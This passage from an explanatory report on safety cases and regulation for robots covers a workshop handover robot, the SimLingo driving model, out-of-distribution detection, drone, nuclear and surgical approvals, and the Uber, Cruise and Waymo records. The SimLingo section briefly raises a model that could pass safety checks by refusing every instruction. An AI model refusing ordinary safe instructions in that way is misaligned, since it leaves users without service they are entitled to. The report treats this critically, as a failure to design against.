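| The controller limits pressure | The tests used an empty gripper | Pressure tests with every tool, or covers for sharp tips |
| The controller limits pressure | A mechanic leaning over the bench reaches in above the scanner's beam | Tests in that posture, or a second sensor |
| The controller limits pressure | Someone has changed the speed setting since the tests | A daily check of the setting against the approved value |
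| The policy presents the handle | Volunteers kept their hands still, while mechanics reach without looking | Supervised trials during real work |
| The policy presents the handle | A new knife has a blade and handle of the same colour | Tests before any tool joins the list |
| The policy presents the handle | The policy mistakes a bump against the bench for a mechanic's pull and lets go | Trials with deliberate bumps |
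| The policy presents the handle | The maker has retrained the policy | Repeat tests of the new version |

Engineers can settle most doubts about the controller with a measurement or an inspection. Listing every doubt about the policy is harder, because nobody can be sure which other features of a knife, a glove or a posture affect the network. Thirty thousand successful handovers are evidence only about the conditions that the testers thought to include or that happened to arise.

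Passing the test would also leave some danger. If the workshop makes 200 knife handovers a day, a rate of one in 10,000 means a blade-first handover every 50 days. The maker would do better to store each knife in a rigid sheath that the mechanic removes than to collect more evidence. The blade's direction then matters much less, and similar covers on the screwdrivers deal with the pressure problem. Writing the case improved the design by showing which claim was hardest to support.

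### SimLingo, a driving model that takes instructions

The workshop robot also responds to speech, so a mechanic could ask it for something dangerous. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in SimLingo, a model that drives a simulated car from camera images and instructions worded like speech. SimLingo is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, meaning a single network handles the images, the words and the driving.

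The researchers began with the hazard analysis that carmakers normally use. They listed nine driving situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing, and considered what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. Telling the car to reverse, for example, could send it into a pedestrian. They also added what should happen when the instruction is safe, which the usual analysis leaves out, so that a car couldn't pass by refusing every instruction.

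They drew two GSN patterns from this analysis, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts suitable ones. Each pattern divides its claim by driving situation, because an instruction to turn left may be safe on an empty road but deadly at a busy junction. The patterns would transfer easily to the workshop robot, since "Pass me the knife" is a reasonable request from a mechanic at a bench but not from one on a ladder with no free hand.

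Yu and colleagues could therefore specify what must be shown, but their evidence is much weaker. They do not report how often SimLingo rejects a dangerous instruction or wrongly refuses a safe one. They developed the two goals about instructions in detail, but the top claim, that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, also depends on other goals, such as processing camera images properly. That claim applies only to a simulator in which vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. Real pedestrians do not behave randomly, so a company that wanted to use the model on a road would need new evidence for nearly every claim. The researchers plan further studies with other models and real driving.

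The method also needs someone to label each instruction as safe or dangerous in each situation. This is manageable for nine driving situations but not for open-ended requests in a household.

### Noticing the unfamiliar

Nobody can list every doubt about a learned policy in advance, so engineers want the robot to notice when its situation differs from those in its training and tests. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews how it could support a safety case.

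They distinguish an operational design domain from the part of it that a model has learned. In their example of a European car that reads road signs, a Chinese sign lies outside the domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may have seen too few examples to learn it. The model may also have failed to learn another European sign because of how the developers trained it, even though the data were adequate. Approval for "European roads" would cover both European signs, and the car could misread either.

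Before deployment, a detector can reveal gaps in the training data, which the maker can fill or exclude from the domain. During use, it can make the robot slow down or stop, and the maker can check its alarm record to see whether the workshop still resembles the one in the safety case. If alarms increase after the mechanics change to black gloves, the maker knows that the old handover tests may no longer apply. Detectors that compare new images with the training data are less useful for the third kind of sign, because the model gets the image wrong even though it resembles the training data.

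The detector's error rates also belong in the safety case. Suppose a workshop's robots make 1,000 handovers a day and one of these involves something unfamiliar. A detector that catches 90% of unfamiliar handovers and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones would produce about 11 alarms a day, and only one in 12 would be real. Mechanics would soon learn to ignore them. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce the false alarms, but it would also miss more of the unfamiliar handovers.

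### The Nimrod and Leveson's objection

In September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. The Nimrod Review (2009), an official inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

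According to the Review, the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years. They came to treat the safety case as a way to document that belief, and BAE Systems handed over its part with about 40% of the hazards still open. Haddon-Cave recommended calling safety cases "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. A robot maker with a long run of successful handovers could easily make the same mistake, especially if it has already promised customers a delivery date.

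Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that asking people to show a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that agrees with them and explain away the rest. She would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. She also found little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, since most of the published support was opinion or accounts of using them. The applications of AMLAS don't fill that gap. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* shows that engineers can complete the process for a learned component, but not that fewer people get hurt as a result.

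The usual answer to confirmation bias is to have someone else look for flaws in the case. AMLAS requires independent verification, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a government body or accredited third party check each case for completeness and confirm that its evidence is authentic. But the Nimrod project had an independent adviser, and the Review found that this adviser, the company QinetiQ, had not checked the work properly. Besides independence, an assessor needs enough time, access to the raw test results and the authority to refuse approval.

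The maker can also write objections into the case. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for an objection that would overturn a claim, such as the doubts about the workshop robot. The 2021 edition of the GSN standard includes a way to draw defeaters beside the claims they challenge, so a reader can see which objections the maker considered and how it answered them. This partly achieves what Leveson wants, because the maker now has to look for reasons why the robot is unsafe. A team could still list weak objections and leave out the serious ones, so at least some should come from people outside the project. Yu and colleagues mention several attempts to generate defeaters with language models. These models could add objections with little effort but might miss the same hazards as a learned policy.

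The third response is to keep the case up to date. A case for an offshore platform may stay accurate for years, but a robot's policy can change every month. Lee and colleagues propose linking claims to current measurements. New test results and field data would then update the case automatically, and a registry would keep each approved version. If the workshop robot handed someone a knife blade first, that would immediately count against the claim about knives, and the maker would have to decide whether the robot could keep handling them.

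Updating works only if the maker knows when something has changed. Lee and colleagues warn that many AI products depend on a model from another company, which may alter it without notice. If the workshop robot sends its camera images to such a model, the maker could be relying on 30,000 handovers made with a version that no longer exists. The maker could prevent this by keeping its own fixed copy of the model. If the supplier won't allow that, it should at least have to announce every change, and the robot should stop handing over knives until the new version passes the tests.

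## How have drones, nuclear robots and surgical robots been cleared for use?

Some regulators already decide whether companies may use particular robots around people. A European company normally submits a safety case before it flies delivery drones out of its pilots' sight, and a British nuclear site does the same before it brings in a robot. In the United States, the maker of a surgical robot usually has to show that the robot resembles a device already on sale. People steer or closely supervise most of these machines, so the machines' record is only a partial guide to robots run by learned policies.

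### A delivery flight under SORA

EU law divides drone flights into three categories. "Open" flights pose little risk and need no permission, while "certified" flights, such as those carrying passengers, need approval much like that for ordinary aircraft. Most deliveries beyond the pilot's sight fall between the two, in the "specific" category, and the operator needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority. Operators usually apply using a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The current version is in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), published by the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA.

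SORA's target is fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who are not involved in the flight. EASA chose this figure to match the risk from crewed aircraft. By the rule of three, demonstrating it directly would take about 3 million flight hours without a death. SORA avoids this by separating how often a drone goes out of control from how likely the crash is to kill someone. If one loss of control in 1,000 is fatal, the drone can be allowed one loss of control per 1,000 hours, which 3,000 hours without one would be enough to show. SORA then translates the permitted rate into requirements for design, training and procedures.

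Suppose a company wants to deliver groceries in a suburb with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre. Its drone is 1.5 metres across, flies at up to 30 metres per second and carries a parachute. SORA's table combines the drone's size and speed with the population density, and gives this flight a ground risk class of 6 on a scale from 1 to 10. A difference of one class usually represents about a tenfold change in risk.

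The company can lower the ground class by one point because most people under the route are indoors and the drone is too light to break through a roof. The parachute lowers it by another point, to a final class of 4, if the company has medium-strength evidence that it works. The company must also recalculate where the drone could land, because a parachute drifts in the wind.

Air risk has four classes, from *a*, where the drone will almost never meet a crewed aircraft, to *d*, where it may often meet one. If this route is in class *b*, the drone needs a fairly simple way to avoid other aircraft, such as descending quickly to a height where none fly.

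The ground and air classes together determine the assurance level, which EASA calls the SAIL and numbers from I to VI. The suburban flight is at level III. Small changes to the plan alter the level and therefore who checks the drone's design.

| Version of the flight | Ground class | Air class | Assurance level | Check on the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No parachute | 5 | b | IV | EASA verifies it |
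| Parachute with medium-strength evidence | 4 | b | III | Authority may accept the designer's statement |
| Parachute with high-strength evidence | 3 | b | II | As above, but EASA verifies the parachute |
| Medium-strength parachute, busier airspace | 4 | c | IV | EASA verifies it |
| Medium-strength parachute, busiest airspace | 4 | d | VI | EASA issues a type certificate, as for an airliner |

The company therefore doesn't need a design review by EASA if it fits the parachute. This gives it a good reason to fit the parachute, but also a reason to overstate how well the parachute works.

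SORA has 17 safety objectives, and the assurance level sets how strong the evidence for each must be. At level III, only the operating procedures need high-strength evidence. Nine objectives, including maintenance, crew training and coping with bad weather, need medium-strength evidence. Six, including the reliability of the drone's design and its radio link, need only low-strength evidence, for which the operator's own declaration is usually enough. The last objective, building essential parts to an airworthiness standard, does not apply until level IV.

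The company must also consider where the drone might go if it flew out of control. It could travel 5.4 kilometres in three minutes at full speed. If the drone has only the least demanding safeguards against flying away, the company may not fly it within a kilometre of an outdoor gathering of more than 40,000 people, so it has to check when local football matches are being played.

Finally, the company collects its claims, arguments and evidence in a portfolio, which EASA describes as a safety case. At level III, the portfolio contains more about where and how the company flies than about the machine. This is reasonable for a drone that will probably hit nobody if it fails, but less so for a robot that is always within reach of a person. SORA also counts only deaths, whereas a household robot is more likely to injure people than to kill them.

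Manna, a drone delivery company with operations in Ireland, obtained a level III authorisation from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority in 2026. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Manna becomes first drone delivery company to be awarded SAIL III authorisation*, which relies on the company's press release, a separate firm, Marshall, reviewed the drone's flightworthiness. Since 2021, Manna has also held an Irish certificate that lets it authorise some of its own operations. Under such a certificate, the regulator checks the company's competence instead of approving every new operation.

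### The unfinished American rule

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has so far permitted many flights beyond the pilot's sight through individual waivers. It has also certified seven drone operators under its rules for small air carriers, according to the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026*. A proposed rule, Part 108, would make flights beyond the pilot's sight routine. According to *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the rule is likely to help deliveries, farming and emergency services by removing the need for case-by-case waivers. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* reports that drones would have to stay at or below 400 feet and take off from sites with controlled access.

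The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and must by law issue the final version by 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that, as of 3 December, the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, which had received it in July.

The main dispute is over right of way. The proposal would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones in some airspace, but not around airports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. Ryan notes that the FAA reopened public comments on this point in January, and that a congressional watchdog later found gaps in the agency's plans for preventing collisions. The rule would shift some of the burden of avoiding drones onto pilots who already use the airspace. Robots on pavements raise the same issue if pedestrians have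 to step aside for them.

### Learned components in aviation

None of SORA's 17 objectives specifically addresses machine learning. A drone with a learned component can therefore fly in a low-risk operation if the operator meets the ordinary objectives, helped by protections such as a parachute that works independently of the software.

EASA is writing separate guidance for learned components. In a September 2026 paper for a conference of aviation regulators (EASA, 2026), it lists the evidence it wants, including whether the training data represent real conditions, how the model handles unusual cases and how the operator will detect declining performance. The more people rely on the output, the stronger the evidence should be. If someone independently checks everything a software tool produces, the tool may need no approval of its own. But EASA warns that having a person "in the loop" is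 not enough, because people may trust the system too much or too little.

The specifications that EASA proposed in November 2025 cover systems that assist people or work with them. Unmanned Airspace reports that they apply to supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA will deal with reinforcement learning and generative AI later. The proposals would not cover a drone that flew without human supervision and used a policy learned through reinforcement learning, and either feature alone would exclude it.

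### How a robot enters a British nuclear site

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals for nuclear sites and lets each site's licensee decide how to meet them. The licensee must show in its safety case that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable". In British law, this means taking every available precaution unless its cost or difficulty is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. RAIN Hub, a nuclear robotics research programme, states in its *RAIN-Hub-Year-Two-Report* that a site must thoroughly assess any new equipment before using it.

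This assessment includes the robot's benefits. If a robot can cut up contaminated equipment, a worker does not have to put their hands near it, and the licensee can compare the radiation dose this prevents with the new dangers the robot introduces.

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) notes that few operating nuclear sites use AI, and even fewer rely on it for safety. The most detailed published British example is an exercise rather than an approval. In *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE*, Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024) began a safety case for a robotic glovebox, a sealed container for handling radioactive samples. The team had a real glovebox with two robot arms, and imagined adding AI to identify a sample, then cut, clean and package it.

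The team used SACE, the York method for whole robots, and had completed its first two stages when they wrote the paper. For each decision the robot might make, they compared the true state of the glovebox with the robot's estimate of it. If the robot misidentified an object, for example, it might cut something it should leave alone. This comparison produced a very long list of possible outcomes, so the team rated their severity and concentrated on those that could hurt someone.

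The sealed box made this manageable because it controls the lighting, pressure and humidity, which left fewer conditions that could lead the robot into a dangerous decision. The team found that people outside could suffer cuts, indirect exposure to radiation or, if the whole system failed, direct exposure. But SACE gave no method for confirming that the team had considered every relevant condition, and they relied on colleagues to review the list. Mulvana and colleagues caution that a working glovebox might handle a wider range of objects than the one in their example.

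The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) used the glovebox case in a trial with the Environment Agency, in which regulators and companies discussed how they might assess AI before anyone applied for permission. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* describes the mock safety case on which the workshops were based. One of the two uses of AI in the trial was controlling robots in confined spaces in real time, according to Operations Engineer. The regulators concluded that there was "limited established relevant good practice" for regulating AI, World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* (2023) reported.

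ONR (2026) reports that a second trial, which ended in 2026, involved more than 20 people from ten organisations. They examined systems that classify camera images and found no fundamental reason why they would be incompatible with existing regulation. This is encouraging but limited evidence for robots, because a system that labels images does not move anything. The trial also aimed to speed up the use of AI, and its conclusions do not bind ONR, which would have an independent team assess any real application.

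ONR accepts that new technology may temporarily increase uncertainty, and suggests extra protection during commissioning and early operation until the licensee has learned more about the risks from using it. The licensee must still keep the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable throughout.

### What six British regulators and safety bodies asked for

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop held in Manchester in September 2024. Six bodies responsible for workplace safety, nuclear sites, railways, shipping, the environment and aviation gave talks. Groups then discussed how the safety case for each of four inspection robots should differ from one for a machine with a human operator.

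| Robot | Task | Some points for the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled railway robot | Look for landslips and overgrown plants | Keep off operational areas; cope with trespassers |
| Wheeled nuclear robot | Photograph a radioactive room | Avoid missing inspection points; handle failures without human help |
| Pair of underwater robots | Examine and grip the supports of a pier | Perform as well after many repetitions; establish who is accountable |
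| Firefighting drone | Find fires and spray them | Cover unsafe decisions as well as technical faults |

The nuclear group advised limiting safety claims to the robot's autonomous parts and using proven technology elsewhere. For example, an ordinary control system drives the nuclear robot, and a runtime monitor that engineers can verify mathematically enforces its safety rules. The new safety argument could then cover a small part of the robot, while established standards cover its motors and battery.

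This works less well when one network does most of the job, such as interpreting a request, finding an object and moving the arm, because the autonomous part then includes nearly everything that could go wrong. Engineers also have to check how errors spread from one part to another. Even if the nuclear robot never hits anything, a mapping error could make it skip a corroded pipe and allow a leak months later.

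Participants across the groups wanted simulation, physical tests and trials in real conditions, along with evidence that an operator could intervene effectively and tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent. Abeywickrama and colleagues kept the answers anonymous and grouped them by theme, so readers cannot tell which regulator would insist on which evidence. The participants were also discussing hypothetical cases and did not have to approve or refuse a robot.

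### Surgical robots and clearance by similarity

The FDA cleared the da Vinci surgical robot for general keyhole surgery in July 2000. The surgeon moves hand controls at a console, and instruments inside the patient copy the movements. Its maker, Intuitive Surgical, submitted a comparison of 113 patients who had robotic operations with 132 who had ordinary keyhole surgery. The results were similar, although the robotic operations took 40 to 50 minutes longer.

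The company used the 510(k) route, named after a section of US law, in which a maker shows that its new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Both devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety question, and the maker must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the old one. Intuitive's later models, including the da Vinci 5 in 2024, were also cleared this way.

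To get 510(k) clearance, a maker mainly argues that its device is comparable to an older one. It may also submit a good deal of evidence, including hazard analysis and clinical results, but it does not have to make a safety case, which would be a complete argument that the device is safe enough for each operation surgeons will perform with it. If the older device has an undiscovered problem, the new one can share it and still be cleared. In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine criticised the route for this reason and recommended replacing it, but the FDA declined.

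Operations with similar early results can also have different results years later. In 2018 Pedro Ramirez and colleagues published a randomised trial comparing keyhole and open surgery for early cervical cancer. After four and a half years, 86% of the keyhole patients were alive without the disease, compared with 96.5% of the open-surgery patients. Surgeons used a robot in only about a sixth of the keyhole operations, so the trial is better evidence about keyhole surgery than about robots. But the FDA warned in 2019 that nobody had established the safety of surgical robots for preventing or treating cancer.

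### Fourteen years of accident reports

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), by Homa Alemzadeh, the safety-case critic Nancy Leveson and others, analysed 10,624 reports that the FDA received about surgical robots between 2000 and 2013. They included 8,061 reports of malfunctions, 1,391 of injuries and 144 of deaths. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into patients in nearly 15% of the reports, and electricity arced from instruments in about 10%.

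From 2007, reported injuries and deaths stayed at roughly 83 per 100,000 robotic operations. The rate of injuries, deaths and switches to another surgical method was about twice as high in heart, chest, head and neck operations as in gynaecology and urology, where surgeons used robots most. The same clearance therefore covered operations with quite different levels of risk.

These figures do not give the true accident rate. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events, but doctors and patients report voluntarily, and many events never reach the database. A report also does not establish that the robot caused the harm, since some patients would have died in any operation. Reports may increase because there are more accidents or because publicity encourages people to report old ones. The database has no matching count for surgery without robots, so it cannot show whether robotic surgery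 is safer.

In about a tenth of the reports, the surgical team responded to a robot failure by interrupting the operation, most often to finish it without the robot. The surgeon was an essential safeguard that the robot's maker did not have to build.

### Updates and autonomous surgery

A maker normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety. This rule suits hardware better than a model that is retrained every few months. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then release the updates described in the plan without a new application.

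Under the FDA's guidance, the maker's plan should describe the planned changes, explain how they will be made and tested, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a plan for software that outlines the bile duct on a surgeon's screen might allow retraining on images from more hospitals, provided that each version still finds the duct in 98% of a fixed set of test images and does no worse for any group of patients. The maker would not release a version that failed. Letting the software cut tissue would change its intended use, so the maker would have to apply again.

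Under the plan, the FDA focuses on the test that every version must pass rather than on each version, so a weak test would let through one bad update after another. A fixed set of images would also not be enough to test a learned policy that moves instruments, so each version would need its own physical trials.

Most surgical robots on the market make few decisions themselves. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, a 2024 review, found 49 that the FDA had cleared from 2015 to 2023. Of these, 86% only assisted while the surgeon kept control. Another 6% had "conditional autonomy", in which the robot carries out a task under the surgeon's supervision. The FDA listed only two of the 49 as using machine learning. One robot for knee replacements cuts bone automatically, following a plan the surgeon has approved. Bone suits this approach because, unlike soft tissue, it keeps its shape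 between the scan and the cut.

Learned policies have begun to operate on soft tissue in the laboratory. In 2025 Ji Woong Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported a robot that learned part of a gallbladder removal from recordings of people doing it. Without human help, it completed all 17 steps of placing clips and cutting between them on each of eight gallbladders from dead pigs, which do not bleed or breathe. Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate of 69%, so the result is impressive as research but far short of what an approval would need.

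### What carries over to generalist robots

Drones, nuclear robots and surgical robots all benefit from restricted settings. A hospital can similarly restrict its medicine cart, but a household cannot easily restrict a robot that works in the rooms where people live. Operators using SORA can estimate from a population map how many people a falling drone might hit, but they could not use a map to predict when a toddler will crawl behind a household robot.

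Some workplaces can also rely on trained operators. Mechanics can learn, as surgeons do, when to stop a robot and how to finish the job by hand. Most people who buy a home robot will have no such training. Remote operators could help, but a company hoping to make money from home robots will want each operator to supervise several, whereas a surgeon watches one robot throughout an operation. An operator looking at another screen may not notice in time that a robot has picked up a hot pan.

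The single defined task is the hardest feature of these cases to carry over to generalist robots, which have no fixed use. The glovebox team could examine each decision because the robot had only a few things to do. A change plan works because the device keeps the same intended use, and clearance by similarity needs an earlier device with that use. A regulator could approve a household robot for folding laundry and require the maker to block everything else, but customers would then pay for a generalist robot and be able to use it for only one task.

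## What happened when driverless cars were let onto public roads?

Driverless cars are the best available guide to deploying robots among the public because they use the same streets as everyone else. Uber, Cruise, Waymo and Tesla all put automated cars on public roads, after showing officials very different amounts of safety evidence.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

When Uber began testing in Arizona, an order from the state's governor allowed companies to run automated cars on public roads without applying, as long as someone could direct the car if necessary. A second order, in March 2018, required a written statement from companies whose cars had nobody inside. Uber kept an operator behind the wheel, so it submitted none. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Arizona had collected no safety information from the companies.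 Uber's test cars had already had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, most of them minor.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the software did.

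| Seconds before impact | Speed | Software's response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected the woman and classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Classed her as a bicycle, at first standing still |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Classed her as an unknown object partly in its lane, and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Recognised an imminent collision and held back the brakes for one second |
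| 0.2 | 41 mph | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It also made no allowance for people who cross away from a marked crossing, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians.

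Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the software didn't alert the operator until the second had passed. Even then, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. If the car had braked at 7 m/s², the software's maximum, as soon as it recognised the danger, it would have hit her at under 20 mph instead of 39, assuming the brakes acted instantly. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

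The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one the previous autumn. It rarely checked the recordings from its operator-facing cameras, although the checks it made over ten months had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

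Uber stopped testing the next day, and the governor suspended its permission a week later. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, its cars kept to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, with two operators in each car. Uber had removed the braking delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on and created a safety department. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software detected the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

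A reviewer could have found the worst of these problems without a road test, because the braking delay and the reliance on a single unmonitored operator were both written design decisions. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application explaining how they would handle crashes and inattentive operators, and that experts evaluate it before the state grants a permit. Liability did little to correct Uber in this case. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

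### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

California required more. By October 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to operate without a safety driver. To get one, a company had to describe its testing and certify that it was satisfied its cars were safe. Cruise also had permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to charge for rides. KQED reports that the commission authorised both Cruise and Waymo that August.

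San Francisco had asked the commission to make the cars meet safety requirements before expanding, according to the City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). A week after the commission approved the expansion, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the car's passenger was hurt. The DMV asked Cruise to scale back.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. Koopman (2024) reconstructs the car's actions in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, using an investigation that Cruise commissioned.

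The car had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. Nearly five seconds before it hit her, its predictions showed that she and the Nissan might collide, but its software did not account for collisions between other road users. The car lost reliable track of her after the Nissan hit her and sent no command to brake until a quarter of a second before impact. It could have avoided hitting her by braking when she entered its lane, about half a second earlier.

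The car ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over because it had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because her trapped body was making a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. One of the car's cameras had her lower legs in view throughout.

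Pulling over was a safety measure meant to get a damaged car out of traffic. It is a real example of a dangerous fallback, like the emergency stop that makes a humanoid fall on someone. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car when it was already moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by having cars wait for remote confirmation after hitting a pedestrian, or by keeping a safety driver on board.

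Cruise met state officials the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video shown to them ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not tell them that it had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full recording on 13 October. Cruise said at the time that it had shared the full video. Koopman recounts that investigators hired by Cruise later blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

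On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing. The main grounds, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), were that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no end date, but Cruise could still test with a safety driver. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a crash. Many of its leaders lost their jobs, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

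The permit did not prevent the Cruise failure, and more test miles probably would not have revealed it, because a car could drive for years without another vehicle throwing a pedestrian in front of it. It would have been more useful to ask how the car is designed to act after it hits someone, and what happens if it is wrong about where that person is. Keeping the car still until a human has looked is a simple rule that works even when the software has lost track of the victim. A safety case reviewed by someone outside the company might have led to that rule.

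The permit was more useful afterwards, because it let officials stop the service immediately and gave them legal grounds to act on the missing footage. But they depended on Cruise for the evidence. If another agency hadn't mentioned the dragging, the cars might have kept operating with the same fault. A robot maker's duty to report injuries therefore needs to cover the raw recordings as well as the company's own account.

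### Waymo's readiness process

The same two California agencies regulated Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Each Waymo software release must also pass an internal review. According to Waymo, staff assess the release against acceptance criteria for the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the company's operations. The safety case describes that process and presents the test results to support the claim that the release poses no "unreasonable risk".

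One of Waymo's benchmarks is a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and looking at the hazard, which is a harder standard than the average driver. Waymo's engineers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver in turn with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. After deployment, Waymo uses its crash record to check whether its process for approving releases works.

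This process is much more developed than Uber's was in 2018. Waymo still writes the criteria and decides whether a release meets them, and its public description doesn't show how a particular release performed. California separately approves where the cars may operate. According to a Waymo filing, the DMV approved a larger area on 21 November 2025, and the company then asked the utilities commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

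### How safe are Waymo's cars?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company's own analysis compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
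| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

At the human rates, cars driving the same distance would have been in about 1,020 injury crashes. Waymo's cars were in about 180, regardless of fault. The reduction was largest in crashes between vehicles at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes and the human rates would give 404. It was much smaller in front-to-rear collisions, where Waymo had 88 and the human rates would give 169.

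Waymo counted its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. It counted human drivers' crashes from police records, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the human figure for injury crashes, because people don't report an estimated 32% of them to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries have no such correction.

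Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes the data, and its researchers have described the methods in peer-reviewed papers. The comparison does not adjust for the time of day, and it combines every software version since the service began. The human benchmark is also open to Koopman's objection about drunk drivers and old cars. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, based on insurance claims, answers part of that objection. Across 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

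The best independent check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and trivial scrapes, then judged which remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than people, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

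The two analyses agree closely on injuries, which is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets. They provide less evidence about deaths. Waymo reports that it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes alone, which is consistent with the distances Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed.

### Construction zones on the freeway

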